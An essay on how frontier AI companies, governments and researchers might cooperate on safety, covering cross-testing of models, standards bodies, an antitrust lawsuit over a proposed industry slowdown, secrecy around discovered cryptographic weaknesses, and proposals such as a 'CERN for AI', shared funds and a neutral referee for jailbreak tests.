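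Anthropic's result for o3 is fairly credible because it favoured a competitor. But the companies tested models that customers were already using, so any faults they found had already reached the public. Testing models before release would be more useful, but each company would then have to trust a rival with an unreleased product.

Government institutes are easier to trust with a company's model because they do not sell AI. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was first called, began in November 2024 with nine countries and the European Union. Its members have tested the same models together to see whether their methods give consistent results. The network helps governments agree on how to test models, but it cannot force companies to provide them.

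OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are among the backers of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which they can support without disclosing anything to one another. It is too early to judge the project by its results, because basic research takes years to prove useful.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning a standards body, as OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body is modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. FINRA, however, answers to the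 Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency. Without a similar supervisor, the new body would find it much harder to convince outsiders that it was strict with its founders.

On 29 September the same three companies, along with Meta, xAI and Nvidia, signed a White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It commits them to internal controls and independent audits, but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it leaves the industry to regulate itself. The ATLAS memorandum was unenforceable too, but a physicist who broke it risked getting a worse detector.

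### The antitrust dispute

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress, and governments to seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November. Anthropic could take this step alone, but it needed its rivals' cooperation to limit the pace of the whole industry.

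The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that Amodei asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin.

Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies' leaders agreed to slow down when they publicly supported Amodei's proposals, and that customers would get less for their money. Huamani (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. The plaintiffs also cite a July 2026 statement in which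 senior employees of several labs described the pressure not to slow down alone.

A signed pact to delay new models would be much closer to what the plaintiffs describe than a favourable reply to an essay, which is not obviously an agreement. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. But according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, courts condemn a few kinds of agreement whatever the justification, and a pact to hold products back could be one of them. An agreement to exchange jailbreaks would probably come under the rule of reason.

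An agreement among AI labs to slow down may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that stopped members of the National Society of Professional Engineers from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

An expert cites this case in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), for which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, an American business group, asked antitrust experts whether cooperation on AI safety needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another preferred direct regulation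 to cooperation between companies, and at least one was willing to consider an exemption. The Chamber published the answers anonymously and without a tally, so they are better evidence of the arguments than of how many experts hold each view.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are revising their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, wants the new guidelines to protect general collaborations with a combined market share of up to 20 percent, and research collaborations up to 25 percent. This would help small companies, but the leading AI labs together probably have a much larger share. The Mercatus Center, a research centre in Virginia, asks for clearer rules on particular activities, including joint safety tests and standards. These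 rules would be more useful to the labs.

Congress could also create an antitrust exemption for AI labs. Lawfare suggests modeling it on the existing exemption for some sharing of information about cyberattacks. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July 2026 to protect AI labs that share information about threats. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports an attempt to pass an exemption as part of a larger bill.

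The Trump administration has been hostile to AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the administration's view that the companies want to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. These motives are a good reason for someone other than the companies to set any limit, but they do not prove that a limit is unnecessary.

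Altman and Amodei can both be right, because joint safety work and a joint slowdown raise different legal problems. The Forum's members exchanged information without an antitrust exemption, and so did OpenAI and Anthropic when they tested each other's models. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller also finds more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that fear of an investigation may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. Guidance could probably remove most of that fear, but a company that wants to sign a binding limit on the pace of AI progress would need much firmer protection.

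### Keeping a cryptographic secret

OpenAI and Anthropic have shown restraint together on a narrower matter. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said that they had told the US government about the findings and restricted access to them, and that they would not publish their methods. They are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. They also plan to move their systems to safer cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

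The National Security Agency had already announced that leading AI companies had disclosed such discoveries to it, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that conflicting warnings then unsettled financial markets, and that the government and the companies coordinated their statements to calm fears.

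Agreeing to keep the methods secret was much easier than agreeing to slow AI development. Publishing them would have put the companies' own systems at risk, and neither company lost customers by keeping them secret. The government could advise both on what to disclose. If either company published its methods, the other would know at once, whereas a company that secretly trained a model faster than agreed might not be caught for months.

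The companies committed to restraint in releasing dangerous knowledge but did not announce a pause in the research that produces it. They argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that adversaries could make the same discoveries anyway. The statement is too recent for anyone to tell whether the companies will keep to it.

### A CERN for AI

A "CERN for AI" would go much further than these arrangements, but people use the phrase for very different plans. In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, compared planned European computing centres to CERN. In 2023, Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and colleagues proposed an AI Safety Project that would give leading researchers the computing power and advanced models they need for safety research. That year, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis also proposed an international consortium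 that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI.

The case for sharing is simplest for computing power. European countries built the LHC together because each would have struggled to pay for its own collider, and university researchers likewise cannot afford the largest AI experiments. A public laboratory could also do safety research that benefits every company but that each would rather leave to others.

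CERN's members had a strong reason to stay because they needed a collider that they could not build alone, but AI companies already have their own machines. A company would need some similar reason to give a shared laboratory its newest models, and might refuse because staff from many countries could copy the models. Without them, the laboratory would have to study older models or publicly downloadable ones. That work can still be valuable, but it might miss dangers that appear only in more capable systems.

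Ho and colleagues recognised that their project could draw safety researchers away from AI companies. This is a serious drawback when experienced supervisors are already scarce, because someone inside a company can influence how it trains a model before release.

A shared laboratory could also open too late. The LHC took about 15 years from approval to first collisions. A computing centre is much faster to build than a collider, but governments would still have to agree on a site, a budget and who gets which jobs, all of which ITER's members have argued over.

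The exclusive consortium would also have no rival to check its work or try a different approach. CMS could confirm what ATLAS found, and Celera could try a method that the public genome project had rejected. Whoever controlled the consortium would have enormous power, and forming it would require the United States and China to trust each other far more than they do now. Amodei reports that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but that is a much smaller commitment than a shared laboratory.

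The computing centres are therefore the most practical version, and a safety laboratory could begin in one of them with public models. It could ask companies for newer models once it had proved it could keep them secure.

### Making others' sharing worth having

The companies can cooperate without a common laboratory, and some mechanisms from large scientific projects could help. The genome project's main funders could refuse to pay centres that kept data back. AI companies do not share a funder, but a group could make sharing a condition of seeing what the others share. A company then gains from sharing a finding if

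q × V > c

where *c* is what it loses by sharing the finding, *V* is the value of continued access to the others' findings, and *q* is the chance that the others notice if it keeps the finding back and exclude it. Suppose sharing would cost a company $1 million in lost sales and access is worth $5 million. It should share if the chance of being caught and excluded is more than 20 percent.

That chance was high for the genome centres but is low for AI companies, unless outside evaluators can see the test results and are allowed to report that something is missing. Access must also be valuable to the strongest company, which has the most to share and may have the least to learn. This is easiest to achieve for jailbreaks, because even the strongest company will miss some that others find.

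Governments could add another incentive by making participation a condition of public contracts. They would have to apply the rule to all large developers, or a company that stayed out could gain an advantage over those that took part.

### Promises that an outsider can count

Members of ATLAS put their contributions in writing, and AI companies could do the same with staff and computing power. A company might promise four researchers and 100,000 chip-hours every quarter to a joint study of deception. A fixed amount is better than a percentage, because checking a percentage would require the company to reveal its total computing power. A fixed amount also avoids the ambiguity in OpenAI's promise of 20 percent to its Superalignment team.

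The Forum already requires members to commit money and participation for at least three years, according to a copy of its membership terms on Longterm Wiki. A promise of computing time is harder to keep because a company could need the chips at any time for a new product. An outside auditor would have to count the hours provided, and the company would need to pay a penalty if it fell short. One option is to buy the computing time in advance from a neutral provider, so that an executive cannot take it back.

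The promise should also set a minimum for safety research rather than a limit on product development. A minimum is much easier to defend under competition law because it does not require any lab to hold back a product.

### A referee for tests

ITER's Executive Project Board settled technical disputes where one member's parts met another's. AI companies do not build parts of one machine, but they do need to agree on how to compare their results. Suppose each attempt to jailbreak a model has a 2 percent chance of success, independently of the others. A company that allows one attempt per task will report a success rate of 2 percent. A company that allows ten will report

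1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.18

or 18 percent for the same model. A neutral body could decide how many attempts count as a fair test and what information each company must publish. With six companies, it could also replace 15 separate agreements between pairs.

But a board of AI executives would be deciding how to test their own companies' products and those of smaller competitors. Mills reports that critics already suspect the largest companies of using safety rules to block rivals. Independent specialists should therefore make the final decision after hearing from companies of all sizes. This would work only if companies accepted a test even when their models did badly on it, which is more likely if governments or large customers ask for the results.

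### Paying for work that helps everyone

AI companies could set up a common fund, like ITER's Reserve Fund, for work that benefits them all, such as repeating an important experiment or fixing a security tool they all use. Suppose a new set of tests costs $4 million to build and is worth $1 million to each of six companies. No company would build it alone, but if all six shared the cost, they would gain $2 million in total.

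The companies would have to pay before they knew which of them would benefit most, since each would otherwise be tempted to wait for the others. Someone outside the companies would have to choose the projects. The fund's rules would need to be broad enough to cover unforeseen problems, because ITER's reviewers found its fund too restricted. Researchers should be free to publish results that embarrass a contributor, except for details that would help attackers.

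The Alignment Project already works somewhat like this, with a government institute between the companies and the researchers. It could set aside some of its funding for urgent checks and repairs without waiting for companies to share their unreleased models or agree on how fast to develop new ones.
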